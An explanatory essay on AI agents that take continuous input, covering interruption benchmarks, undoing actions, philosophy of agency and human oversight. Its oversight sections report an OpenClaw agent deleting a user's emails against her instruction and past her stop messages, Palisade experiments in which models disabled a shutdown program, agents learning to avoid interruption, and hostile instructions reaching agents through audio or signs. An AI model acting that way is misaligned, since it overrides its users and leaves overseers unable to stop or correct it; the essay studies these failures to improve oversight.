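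One of the paper's examples shows how an agent can accept a correction but fail to carry it out. The agent is comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It has entered downtown Pittsburgh as the starting point and clicked "Go" when the user asks it to start from Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the change, but it leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the old route. In the successful run, it edits the form and has the map recalculate the route before answering.

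This resembles the case of the voice assistant that acknowledged that a user needed to avoid caffeine and then recommended a drink containing it. But here the outdated information is also on the website, so removing it from the model's context would not be enough. The agent would read it again the next time it looked at the page.

InterruptBench always delivers the message between two actions, so it measures how well a model adapts to new information, not whether it can read while it writes. Gaia2 comes closer to testing the delay before the information arrives, because its simulated phone keeps running while the agent thinks. The interruptions in InterruptBench also don't invalidate the agent's earlier progress. The agent in the map example could type a new starting point, which is much easier than getting a payment back.

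### Undoing an action

An agent can undo some actions completely. If a coding agent edits the wrong file, the user or the agent can restore the old version with Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also has a menu for returning to an earlier point in the session.

For other actions, the agent can only compensate. It can ask for a refund and pay a cancellation fee, or send a second email to correct the first. The result may be acceptable, but the agent has still spent the fee and the recipient has read both emails. Some actions are final, such as deleting the only copy of a photograph or publishing a password. The agent can replace the password, but people who saw the old one still know it.

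Some actions are easy to undo at first but become final later. If an email program waits ten seconds before sending a message, the agent can cancel it during that time. A hotel may refund a room in full until the day before arrival and refund nothing after that.

Removing an action from the conversation also doesn't undo it. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists a function that drops recent turns from the model's context. The function doesn't restore the files the agent changed in those turns, so the model may work with files that don't match its history.

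A hotel booking shows how these differences affect a correction. A user asks an agent to book the nights of 12 and 13 June at €150 a night, but needs 13 and 14 June. One minute into the run, the model starts writing a call to the payment tool, and it finishes the call at 1:05. The payment takes until 1:25, and at 1:40 the agent emails the dates to a colleague travelling with the user.

If the user sends the correction at 1:03, the payment has not been made yet, but a harness that delivers messages only after tool calls return will still let it go through. A model that could read while writing might change the call before finishing it. A much simpler fix is for the harness to check for new messages immediately before any payment, which takes almost no time.

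At 1:15 the payment is in progress. The harness can stop waiting for a reply, but the bank may already have moved the money. When an outside tool call is interrupted, AgentScope, a framework for building agents, adds a result to the context that marks the call as interrupted by the user. This keeps the conversation in order, but it doesn't show whether the hotel received the money. If the agent then books the new dates as though the payment had failed, the user may pay for both bookings. The agent should look up the first booking before it does anything else.

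At 1:30 the agent has the confirmation, and the best action depends on the hotel's terms.

| Terms | Cheapest way to get the right nights | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Free changes | Move the booking by one day | €300 |
| €50 cancellation fee | Cancel and book again | €350 |
| No refund or changes | Keep the booking, add the night of 14 June, and tell the hotel that the guest will arrive a day late | €450 |

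An agent that simply started again with the new dates would bring the total to €600 and leave the user with two bookings. Besides including the new dates in its next answer, the agent has to decide what to do about each action it has already taken.

After 1:40, the agent can't take back the email. It can send a correction, but if the colleague has already bought a train ticket for 12 June, the agent may have no way to recover that money. It would have been safer to ask the user to confirm the dates first, and to pay and send the email as late as possible. Likewise, an agent using asynchronous tools can start a search early without much risk, but it should not start a payment until it has all the information the decision depends on.

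### One agent interrupting another

Agents also send each other messages that are often longer than the recipient needs. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) trains the recipient to cut the sender off once it has received enough. The sender sends its message in chunks of 16 tokens. After each chunk, the recipient produces a single token, yes or no, to decide whether to interrupt. If the token is yes, the sender stops and the recipient replies.

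The researchers tested this on three tasks. In a guessing game, one agent describes a word and another guesses it. In a scheduling task, a traveller arranges meetings with two other agents. In a debate, two agents argue for different answers to an exam question and a moderator chooses between them. The researchers counted the tokens that all the agents wrote, including the decisions.

Simply asking a model to interrupt when it was ready made things worse. In the scheduling task, the listener interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message had almost four chunks. It missed information and had to ask for it again, so the number of messages rose from 11.5 to 15. In the guessing game, GPT-4o usually rated its own understanding as good or full even when its guess was wrong.

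To train a better listener, the researchers took a message and tried interrupting it after each chunk. They let the conversation continue from every one of those points, several messages deep, and compared the results with letting the sender finish. They labeled an interruption as good if

Δcost < 0 and Δperformance ≥ 0

which means that it saved tokens over the whole conversation without lowering the chance of success. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on these labels and called the method HandRaiser. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter listener, averaged over three different senders.

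| Task | Full messages: success, tokens | Sender told to be concise: success, tokens | HandRaiser: success, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 74%, 346 | 75%, 277 | 74%, 262 |
| Scheduling | 27%, 1,361 | 26%, 1,155 | 31%, 1,042 |
| Debate | 52%, 1,531 | 52%, 829 | 58%, 782 |

Across all their tests, the researchers report a saving of 32.2% compared with full messages. But telling the sender to be concise achieves most of that without any training. Compared with concise senders, the trained 8-billion-parameter listener saves only 5% to 10%. It also succeeds slightly more often in scheduling and debate, but the differences are within the reported margins of error.

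Asking the listener for a decision after every chunk also has it write up to L/c extra tokens for a message of L tokens in chunks of c tokens. An interruption that saves at least one chunk saves more tokens than this if L/c < c, or c > √L. Chunks of 16 tokens are therefore large enough for messages of up to about 256 tokens, and longer messages need larger chunks. If the listener never interrupts, the extra tokens save nothing.

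When all three agents in the scheduling task could interrupt each other, the average round fell from 103 tokens to 64. The agents needed about 20 rounds instead of 13, but still used fewer tokens overall. The researchers had trained the listener only for conversations in which one agent could interrupt, and they suggest that further training would help.

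## Whether continuous input makes a model more of an agent

Philosophers usually require more of an agent than carrying out a task for someone. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) explains that they reserve the word "agent" for systems that are autonomous, in the sense that some things are up to them.

A turn-based model may seem to fall short of agency because, when it writes a command, it takes in nothing until the command is finished. A person crossing a room keeps looking and steps around a chair that somebody has just moved. The argument is that an agent acts on its surroundings in light of what it perceives, and those surroundings can change while it acts, so perception and action have to run together. A system that stops perceiving whenever it acts would then be at best a poor agent. If this coupling claim is right, micro-turns and parallel streams make a model more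 of an agent as well as a quicker one.

Su and colleagues don't go that far, but they suggest that a model with parallel streams could run for long periods at a steady pace, such as one row a second, and coordinate live systems. They place this idea in a tradition that includes cybernetics and the robots of Rodney Brooks. Writers in that tradition thought that perception and action belong together, but most of them made more careful claims than the coupling claim.

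### Cybernetics, robots and reactive programs

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In it, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow count behavior as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully in this sense, but a clock doesn't, because its hands don't move toward any final state. The torpedo steers by negative feedback, which means that the gap between it and its target controls the steering, and the steering reduces the gap.

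"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" comes close to the coupling claim when it says that all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feedback. But it requires signals from the goal only "at some time". It classes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, even though the snake gets no new information from the frog once the strike has begun, because the movement is over before a signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. This is consistent with the feedback requirement only if the look before the strike counts as feedback. The paper also holds that continuous feedback makes behavior more effective, particularly when the goal moves, and that prediction helps too, as when a cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be.

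In the 1980s, Brooks built robots at MIT that moved around without a central plan. Most robots of the time built a model of the room, planned a route and then followed it. Brooks's robots instead ran several simple control loops at once, each linking sensors to motors. One loop kept the robot from bumping into things, another made it wander, and higher loops could override lower ones. If somebody put a chair in the way, the robot turned aside without having to revise a plan. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with Brooks's best-known paper, quotes his later clarification that he allowed partial models of the world but rejected explicit representations of goals inside the machine. His views therefore support the coupling claim but fit poorly with the idea that an agent needs lasting goals.

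The surroundings don't have to be physical. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that researchers can study complete agents just as well in operating systems and databases. A folder of files that other people are editing would then be a changing environment for a coding agent, as a crowded room is for a robot.

Computer scientists make a similar distinction. Ngo (2016), in *Reactive and Synchronous Reactive Programming*, explains it using David Harel and Amir Pnueli's terms. A transformational system, such as a compiler, takes an input, computes an output and stops. A reactive system, such as an operating system, keeps exchanging signals with its surroundings. Some reactive systems respond at their own speed, so a user who clicks on a menu has to wait for the next screen. Others have to keep up with their surroundings. This difference goes back to Berry (1989), in *Real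 time programming*. In these terms, a single chat reply is transformational, a whole chat is reactive but the model responds at its own speed, and a voice model that works in 200-millisecond slices has to keep up with the caller.

Peter Wegner, another computer scientist, argued that interactive machines are strictly more powerful than algorithms. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, defended the standard theory of computation against him. The lecturer who wrote the University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper* judged all of his arguments faulty but thought there was a good idea in them. One way to keep the idea and drop the extra power is to write each step of an interactive system as

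(sₜ₊₁, oₜ) = f(sₜ, iₜ)

Here iₜ is the input at step t, oₜ is the output, and sₜ is whatever the system has stored, such as a language model's context. An ordinary algorithm can compute f. The system is interactive because the next input, iₜ₊₁, can depend on oₜ through the outside world.

Suppose a caller says "slower, please" because a voice model is talking too fast. If an engineer later plays a recording of the caller to the same model, with the same random choices, the model performs the same computation and produces the same words. But nobody is responding to the model any more. Coupling requires the model and the caller to affect each other, so nobody could detect it by examining the model alone.

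The enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that starts from living bodies, asks the most of an agent. *Transforming Agency* (2024) applies three conditions from this school to language models:

- individuality: the system produces or at least maintains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings
- normativity: things can go well or badly for it, by standards that come from its own upkeep
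- interactional asymmetry: it is the source of what it does, and regulates its own exchanges with its surroundings

A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it needs sugar to keep doing so, and it does the swimming. The third condition doesn't require more coupling, although the paper also describes action as purposeful "all along its unfolding", which sounds very much like the coupling claim. A hospital patient whom a nurse washes and feeds is in constant exchange with their surroundings, and the exchange serves the patient's interests, but the nurse is the one acting.

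### A chess player, two controllers and a goalkeeper

Four cases help to test the claim. The table shows how long each system may go without being able to use new information.

| | How long new information can't change the action | How fast the situation changes | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess player by post | Days, from posting a move to the reply | Only when a player moves | Yes |
| Digital controller that reads its sensor 100 times a second | 10 milliseconds | Noticeably within tenths of a second | Hardly |
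| Mechanical thermostat | Almost no time | Over minutes | Hardly |
| Goalkeeper who has begun to dive | A few tenths of a second | The ball arrives in under half a second | Yes |

Most people would consider a chess player more of an agent than a thermostat, even though the thermostat responds to its surroundings continuously and the chess player takes turns. This suggests that continuous input isn't what makes something an agent.

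The correspondence chess player gets no news of the game for days and can't take back a move after posting it. This does no harm, because the board doesn't change in the meantime. A defender of the coupling claim could reply that the player is an agent because they are always perceiving and acting, for example when they make tea or answer the door. Perhaps so, but these activities contribute nothing to the chess. A defender who replies this way also drops the original complaint that a turn-based model takes in nothing about its task while it acts.

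Human planning seems to benefit from being less tied to what people are currently sensing. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, Mumford (2026), a mathematician who has worked on computer vision, describes the default mode network. This set of connected brain areas is active when people think about their past, future or relationships instead of what is in front of them. It reaches a key stage at around age five, when children are also starting to remember sequences of events and imagine future ones. Mumford treats these abilities as central to agency, and they are the ones that depend least on current input.

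### Continuity or delay

The digital controller is blind between readings, but this hardly matters. Suppose it keeps a cart over a mark on the floor by driving the cart back at a speed of k times its distance from the mark, with k = 5 per second. A cart that is 10 centimetres off moves back at 50 centimetres a second. If the controller takes a reading every h seconds and holds the speed constant in between, the distance x at each reading is

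xₙ₊₁ = (1 − kh) xₙ

With h = 0.01, the cart covers 5% of its remaining distance after each reading, and after one second 0.6% of the original distance is left. A controller with continuous readings would leave e⁻⁵, or 0.7%.

If the continuous controller takes half a second to turn each reading into movement, it always acts on where the cart was half a second ago, even though its input never stops. It is stable only if k times the delay is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Here the product is 2.5, so the cart swings past the mark by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that follows a moving light. They compared it to the shaking of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. These patients' hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

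A controller with frequent gaps can therefore do much better than one with none, because delay matters most, relative to how fast the controller's surroundings change. A model can also be coupled to its surroundings even if, as Goedecke objects, it never reads and writes at the same moment. Every digital controller alternates in a similar way. A voice model that reacts within 350 to 550 milliseconds is fast enough for conversation, but it would usually be too slow to catch a glass that slips off a table, which reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

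Delay may have little to do with whether a system is an agent. It seems instead to limit how well an agent can do a particular task, and an agent too slow to drive in traffic may still be excellent at correspondence chess. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 met Gaia2's deadlines only when the clock stopped while it reasoned. Stopping the clock made GPT-5 more successful, but it would be strange to conclude that it also made GPT-5 more of an agent.

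A thermostat, by contrast, takes in input continuously but has little or no agency. Its metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating, with no gaps and almost no delay. By the standard of 1943 this is purposeful behavior, because the difference between the actual and set temperatures controls the heating. But a person chose the goal, and a cold room is not bad for the thermostat. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* criticises accounts that take human agency as the standard for every agent, because they also exclude most animals. If agency is instead a matter of degree, the thermostat could rank at the very bottom, but a strip that bent twice as fast would not raise its rank.

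### Guidance during a movement

A penalty kick at 25 metres a second covers the 11 metres to the goal in 0.44 seconds. A goalkeeper who waits to see where the ball goes will often be too late, so many choose a side at about the moment of the kick. They can't change direction in the air, but the dive is still clearly something they do.

Philosophers disagree about why. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* contrasts two theories. Donald Davidson held that a movement is an intentional action only if the right desire and belief caused it. For the goalkeeper, these are the desire to stop the ball and the belief that diving left will stop it. If these causes alone make the dive an action, it doesn't matter what the goalkeeper can perceive on the way down, and the coupling claim fails.

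Harry Frankfurt instead asked whether the person is guiding the movements as they occur. Di Nucci prefers this view, because a movement can have the right causes without being an action. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves the climber so much that the rope slips. The climber's desire and belief caused the fall, but the climber didn't let go intentionally, having already lost control.

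Frankfurt's theory is the best philosophical support for the coupling claim, but it requires less than the claim does. In one of his examples, a driver coasts downhill without touching the controls, satisfied with the car's speed and direction. The driver is still guiding the car because they are prepared and able to intervene. Guidance requires the ability to correct a movement when something goes wrong, but it doesn't require constant correction.

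A turn-based agent lacks this ability for the few seconds in which it writes a payment instruction. A user or the harness may be able to stop the payment, but that would be their guidance, not the model's. The goalkeeper also lacks this ability for a few tenths of a second. Frankfurt's theory can count the dive as an action only if guidance applies to something longer, such as the whole attempt to save the penalty, which includes watching the run-up, choosing a side and getting up for the rebound. By that standard, a coding agent that runs a command, reads the error message and fixes the mistake also has some guidance over its work. Anyone who accepts the gap in the goalkeeper's guidance therefore needs a reason beyond the existence of a gap to object to the agent's.

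Frankfurt's theory also assumes that there is an agent to do the guiding. Carter recalls Frankfurt's example of a pupil that widens as the light fades. The movement is purposive, and the eye keeps adjusting it, but it is not something the person does. Likewise, a model could adjust its output to every new sound, and this would not show whether an agent was making the adjustments.

### What streaming adds

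The most obvious gain is that the user and the model can correct each other promptly. In an illustration by Su and colleagues, a user is typing that they have mixed bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. The model identifies the danger of toxic gas in its thinking stream and writes "STOP" before the user finishes the sentence. A turn-based model could not respond until the user pressed Enter.

For an agent that works alone, correction also keeps errors from accumulating. *Transforming Agency* gives the example of an agent that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy but still ends up with eggshells in the mixture and the cake in the fridge. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and no mistakes are corrected, the chance of getting 35 steps in a row right is about 49%. But an agent can catch many errors by checking the result after each step. Checking during a step helps further only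 if the step takes a long time or is hard to undo.

Streaming also gives a model a sense of elapsed time, though timestamps on messages can give a turn-based model much of the same information.

The third gain, the ability to start unprompted, is the most likely of the gains to make a model more of an agent, because the model makes a decision that the user or the harness used to make. This slightly increases what enactivists call interactional asymmetry.

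The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because the server prompts a streaming model too, once for every slice. A developer could build a slower version of the same arrangement with a timer that prompts a turn-based model every minute to check for work. *Transforming Agency* gives more weight to how a model's own output becomes its next input. It describes a model as rolling downhill from its prompt, but concedes that agent software lets the model partly escape by reshaping the slope as it goes, which turn-based agents already do.

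### What streaming leaves out

A language tutor might be a voice model that corrects a learner's pronunciation in the middle of a word but keeps nothing after the call. Another might answer by email once a day and keep a file of the learner's mistakes, which it uses to plan the next month of lessons. The voice tutor interacts far more closely with the learner, but the email tutor looks more like an agent because it pursues a goal over time and changes with experience.

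Keeping a goal and learning from experience don't depend on streaming. A model keeps a goal as long as the goal is written in its context or files, and a voice model that fills its context quickly may lose the goal sooner. Streaming also doesn't change the weights, so even if a user corrects a model a hundred times in one call, the next call starts with the same weights. Saved notes can help, but they can help a turn-based model just as much.

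Mumford argues that people take about 20 years to develop full agency, through planning, learning to understand other people, and making mistakes. He thinks an AI office assistant would have to start as an apprentice, get to know its colleagues and remember its whole history with them, especially its errors. He doesn't mention continuous input. He calls today's models passive and writes that they have not made decisions that affect the real world, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine and told it to earn enough to keep operating. When an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claude ordered a whole supply, which didn't sell and emptied its account. Faster input would not have prevented this mistake, because Claude didn't recognize that the request was a joke.

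In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) give the fullest enactive argument against treating language models as agents in conversation. They name three things that human speakers have and models lack. The first is embodiment. People talk because of bodily needs, and they can point to shared experiences when words fail. The second is participation. Speakers build meaning together and repair misunderstandings as they go, and in ordinary conversation someone asks for clarification about every 84 seconds. The third is precariousness. A living body is always in danger of falling apart and has to act to keep going, and a conversation can also break down and leave the people in it worse off.

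Birhane and McGann illustrate all three with "algospeak", the substitute words people use to get around automatic filters on social media, such as "unalive" for "dead". People invent these words because they urgently want to discuss a subject, and the words catch on because a community shares the experience behind them. A language model could swap words if a user asked it to, but Birhane and McGann doubt that it would start doing so to continue a conversation that mattered to it.

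They also anticipated the reply that text chat is only a first step toward real-time, embodied conversation. In their view, the simplest form of language is more like play with a baby who can't talk yet than like grammatical text without a body. Such play is crude, but both sides have bodies, take part, and have something at stake. On this view, a faster text model is not a partial version of it.

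Some of their evidence is out of date. They describe voice input as transcription that discards rhythm and tone, but models such as Moshi take in the sound itself. Their example of ChatGPT losing the thread of a conversation is from April 2023. A model that can make listening noises, interrupt to ask what the user means and stop when it has misunderstood has some of the timing that participation requires. But listening while replying doesn't make a model precarious, because ChatGPT would still have nothing at risk in the conversation.

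David Colaço and Philipp Haueis make a related argument that most theories of how the mind works leave out metabolism (summarised in Bownds, 2026, *Minds run on 20 watts*). The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass, uses about 20% of its calories, and has to keep repairing itself. A streaming model also uses power continuously, but the data centre supplies it whatever the model does.

The vending machine is a harder case for the enactive view, because Claude had an account that could run out. An enactivist could answer that the account is the wrong kind of stake, because Anthropic made the rule about staying in business and an empty account doesn't change the network's weights. That answer is consistent, but the argument depends heavily on the idea that an agent's standards must come from maintaining itself. People who don't accept this idea have little reason to accept the conclusion.

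*Transforming Agency* acknowledges a rival to the enactive view, the computational view, on which an agent is a system that draws inferences from representations of the world. For example, a person who reads that it will rain and takes an umbrella makes such an inference, and a language model can make the same one. Streaming only keeps the model's information up to date on this view. A turn-based model can therefore already be an agent on the computational view, while even a streaming model isn't one on the enactive view.

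## What changes for human oversight

People may need to stop a model in the middle of a task, whether or not it counts as an agent. The request to stop has to reach the model or the software around it, whichever receives the request has to act on it, and the action in progress has to end without doing harm.

An in-band stop is a message to the model, such as "please stop deleting those", and works only if the model reads and follows it. An out-of-band stop, such as closing the program or unplugging the computer, acts on the harness, the operating system or the hardware, and ends the run whatever the model does.

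| | In-band stop | Out-of-band stop |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Depends on when the harness passes messages to the model | Fast, if the person can reach the control |
| Compliance | Depends on the model's training and the rest of its context | Doesn't depend on the model, unless it can tamper with the control |
| Safe ending | The model can tidy up, for example by checking whether a payment went through | The run may end halfway through a job, with nothing left running to tidy up |

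Streaming input mainly helps in-band stop messages reach the agent in time. Suppose half of all urgent messages reach a turn-based agent in time, the agent obeys 90% of those, and 80% of the actions it then breaks off end harmlessly. The chance of a successful stop is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 36%. If every message arrived in time, the chance would double to 72%. To raise it further, the agent would have to obey more often, or more of the interrupted actions would have to end harmlessly. The real gain could be somewhat larger, because an agent stopped earlier may have less to break off.

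Coding agents usually have out-of-band stops on the keyboard, but some of these keys don't always stop the agent. GitHub describes Ctrl+C in its Copilot agent as a hard stop and Esc as a more gradual one. If a user has queued a correction and then presses Esc in an emergency, the key clears the queue, including the correction, and leaves the current operation running. Anthropic lists Ctrl+C as the key that cancels Claude Code's current output. To stop helper agents in the background, the user has to press a separate shortcut twice within three seconds.

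### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email. She had used it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a shorter version. The shorter version left out her instruction to wait. The agent began running commands to remove everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep.

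Yue was following on her phone, and at 6:00 PM she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails. It also quotes the agent's reply when Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The reply is weak evidence about what happened during the deletions, because Yue's question restated the instruction. The model could agree that it had broken the rule whether or not the rule had been in its context at the time.

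### Ignored or undelivered

OpenClaw's own documentation suggests that Yue's commands probably did not reach the agent in time. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated summary, instead reports that the agent ignored them.

Clawdbot's *Command Queue* (2026), written when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, lists several ways of handling a message that arrives during a run. The default, "collect", held these messages and delivered them together in a new turn after the run ended. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a mid-January version of the same page in a project derived from OpenClaw, gives the same default, as does the OpenClaw Playbook, an independent guide updated in March. If Yue was using the default setting, the model could not have obeyed or disobeyed her messages while it worked, because they were still in the queue.

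OpenClaw also had an out-of-band stop, which worked from the chat without the model needing to read the message. The harness checked each incoming message and ended the run if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. PC Gamer (2026) reports that someone pointed this out to Yue on X, and that her screenshots show no message consisting only of "stop".

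The developers soon extended the list of stop phrases. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added two of Yue's messages word for word, and the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) include a third.

| Yue's message | Ended a run before the change | Ends a run since version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| The question about what the agent was doing | No | No |
| "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
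| "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

The harness still matches only whole messages, so it would treat "Stop deleting my emails", which isn't on the list, as ordinary text for the model. A looser rule would catch more emergencies but also end runs by accident, for example when a user writes "stop the newsletter". People often use the word "wait" without wanting to end anything, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* no longer lists it as a trigger.

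Whether Yue's messages failed to reach the model depends on her settings. If she had switched her agent to "steer" mode, the model would have received her messages between tool calls and really would have ignored them. OpenClaw saves transcripts of its runs, so hers should show when each message entered the context.

OpenClaw's *Command queue* lists steer as the current default. Steer would have delivered "Do not do that" after the command that was running at the time had finished. But one of the agent's commands carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a single command loops through an entire inbox, a message that waits for it to finish arrives too late to prevent the damage.

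Streaming input would have solved only part of this problem. The model could have abandoned a command it was still writing, but to stop one already running, it would have had to issue another command. The harness can kill a running command without waiting for a model to decide. According to OpenClaw, a plain-language request to stop does not confirm that the work has stopped, whereas a stop command reports what happened.

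Even the stop command can leave processes that the agent started running in the background. It ends the current run, clears queued messages and stops any helper agents the run started. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to kill the background processes, which is again an in-band stop. Yue's solution of killing everything on the host computer avoids this problem, but only for someone who can get to the computer.

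The instruction to wait for approval was also in-band. It existed only as text in the context, so compaction could remove it. If the harness had blocked every delete command until Yue pressed a button, compaction could not have removed the rule. OpenClaw already had a similar setting that makes the harness ask a person about any shell command that isn't on an approved list. Streaming makes in-band rules more likely to be lost, because a model that continuously takes in sound or video fills its context faster and needs compaction more often.

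### Learning to avoid interruption

Nothing suggests that Yue's agent was trying to avoid a stop, but a system that learns from rewards could learn to do so. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to get there, and the robot learns to stay in. Its owners wanted to protect it from the rain but accidentally taught it to avoid its most important job. If the robot could disable its off switch, the same rewards would favor doing that.

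Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s. After each action the robot receives a reward r and finds itself in a new situation s′. It then moves its estimate toward a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) for any action a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action it actually takes next

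Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An example from one of the paper's proofs, with γ = 0.5, shows the difference. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, or move and earn 1 at every step, which is worth 2. But after it moves, a person may interrupt and force it to take an action that earns nothing. One such interruption reduces the value of moving to 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If interruptions happen half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75 on average, slightly less than the 1.8 from staying.

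Sarsa learns from the action the agent actually took, even if a person forced it, so its estimate for moving falls below 1.8 and the agent learns to stay away from the place where people interrupt it. Q-learning always uses the best action available in the new situation, so its estimate remains 2 and the agent keeps moving. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa doesn't. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When a person forces an action, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead.

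The proofs require the stop button to fail sometimes at first, because interruptions that always worked could prevent the agent from ever exploring some situations. In one schedule the proofs allow, the button works with probability 1 − c / ln t at step t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, it works 86% of the time at step 1,000 and 93% of the time at step one million. A smaller c makes failures rarer but also leaves the agent fewer chances to explore. Few people would accept a dangerous machine whose emergency stop was designed to fail sometimes, though such a stop might be tolerable in a simulator.

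These results are hard to apply to language models because most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether these methods can be made safely interruptible.

Orseau and Armstrong's paper deals with something closer to an out-of-band stop. Its button overrides the agent's behavior without changing the agent's observations, so that interruptions don't look like part of the task. An in-band stop, by contrast, is itself an observation. If developers train a streaming model on tasks in which users often say "stop", and a stopped task gets less reward than a finished one, the model could learn to steer conversations away from the point at which people object. Discarding the interrupted runs isn't a reliable fix, since the paper warns that this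 is also likely to bias what the agent learns.

A system that plans ahead might resist shutdown without ever having experienced one. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains that a system that pursues goals and understands it can't achieve them while switched off will by default act to stay on. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong describe an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, and prove that it can be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. This shows that even a very capable agent need not resist shutdown, but not whether any particular language model will.

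### Whether models accept shutdown

Experiments on real models have had mixed results. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had models work through a series of simple mathematics problems on a computer. Partway through, the models received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others disabled the shutdown program and carried on, in some cases despite instructions to allow it.

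People disagree about why the models resisted shutdown. One explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks, so they learn to remove obstacles, including a shutdown. Another is that the instructions conflicted. The models had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and the instructions didn't make clear which mattered more. When researchers at Google DeepMind stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied, which supports the second explanation. In Palisade's later experiments, clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in every model.

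The models in those experiments are now several generations old, and the results changed a lot with the wording, so they can't show how often the models of late 2026 fail. Someone who types "stop" in a panic will rarely explain how the request ranks against the original task. A model that needs that explanation before it will stop is unsafe to rely on, whether or not it has anything like a wish to keep running, so the dispute over motives matters less to a user than it might seem.

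The experiments also show how an out-of-band stop can lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The shutdown program was on a computer where the models could edit files, so it worked only if they didn't tamper with it. The same could happen with a personal agent that has full access to the computer it runs on. A stop control is more reliable on a separate machine, or under an account that the agent can't use.

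### More channels and fewer pauses

Streaming could help people supervise agents better. Thinking Machines argues that the interface increasingly pushes people out of AI work because it has no room for them, even when the work would benefit from their involvement. It quotes a developer's report that some users found a recent model too slow to use interactively, and that long autonomous runs brought out more of its coding ability. If interactive use were faster, fewer people might leave an agent alone for an hour and check only the result.

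A person who is present can correct a plan before the agent acts on it. Suppose a voice agent says it is about to book the nights of 12 and 13 June. If the dates are wrong, the user can object mid-sentence, before the agent has written the payment instruction. This prevents the wrong booking if the model uses the correction, but models often fail to do so.

Each input channel can also carry hostile instructions. A text agent may encounter them in a web page or an email. An agent that listens and watches all the time could also receive them from a television, a stranger in the room or a printed sign. Separate streams help a model distinguish its sources, but in tests by Su and colleagues, a simple attack still succeeded about four times in ten.

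Developers can reduce the danger by treating stops differently from other requests. If a stranger stops an agent that is sorting email, the owner loses a few minutes, but a stranger who gives it instructions could make the owner lose the email. It can therefore make sense to let more people stop an agent than give it instructions. This doesn't work for every task, because stopping halfway can be dangerous too, as with a robot carrying something heavy down stairs.

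Continuous action can also remove the pauses in which people approve each step. A turn-based agent finishes writing a tool call before the call runs, so the harness can hold it until someone approves. If a robot adjusts its movements every 200 milliseconds and a person needs two seconds to judge one adjustment, the robot will have made ten more by the time the person decides. The person can then only object to adjustments after they happen.

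When an agent needs approval for each action, it waits while its supervisor looks away, so no bad action goes ahead unseen. An agent that acts unless the supervisor objects keeps going. Suppose the supervisor looks away 10% of the time and would reject one action in a hundred. About one in a thousand of this second agent's actions would then be both bad and unseen, which is 18 an hour at five actions a second.

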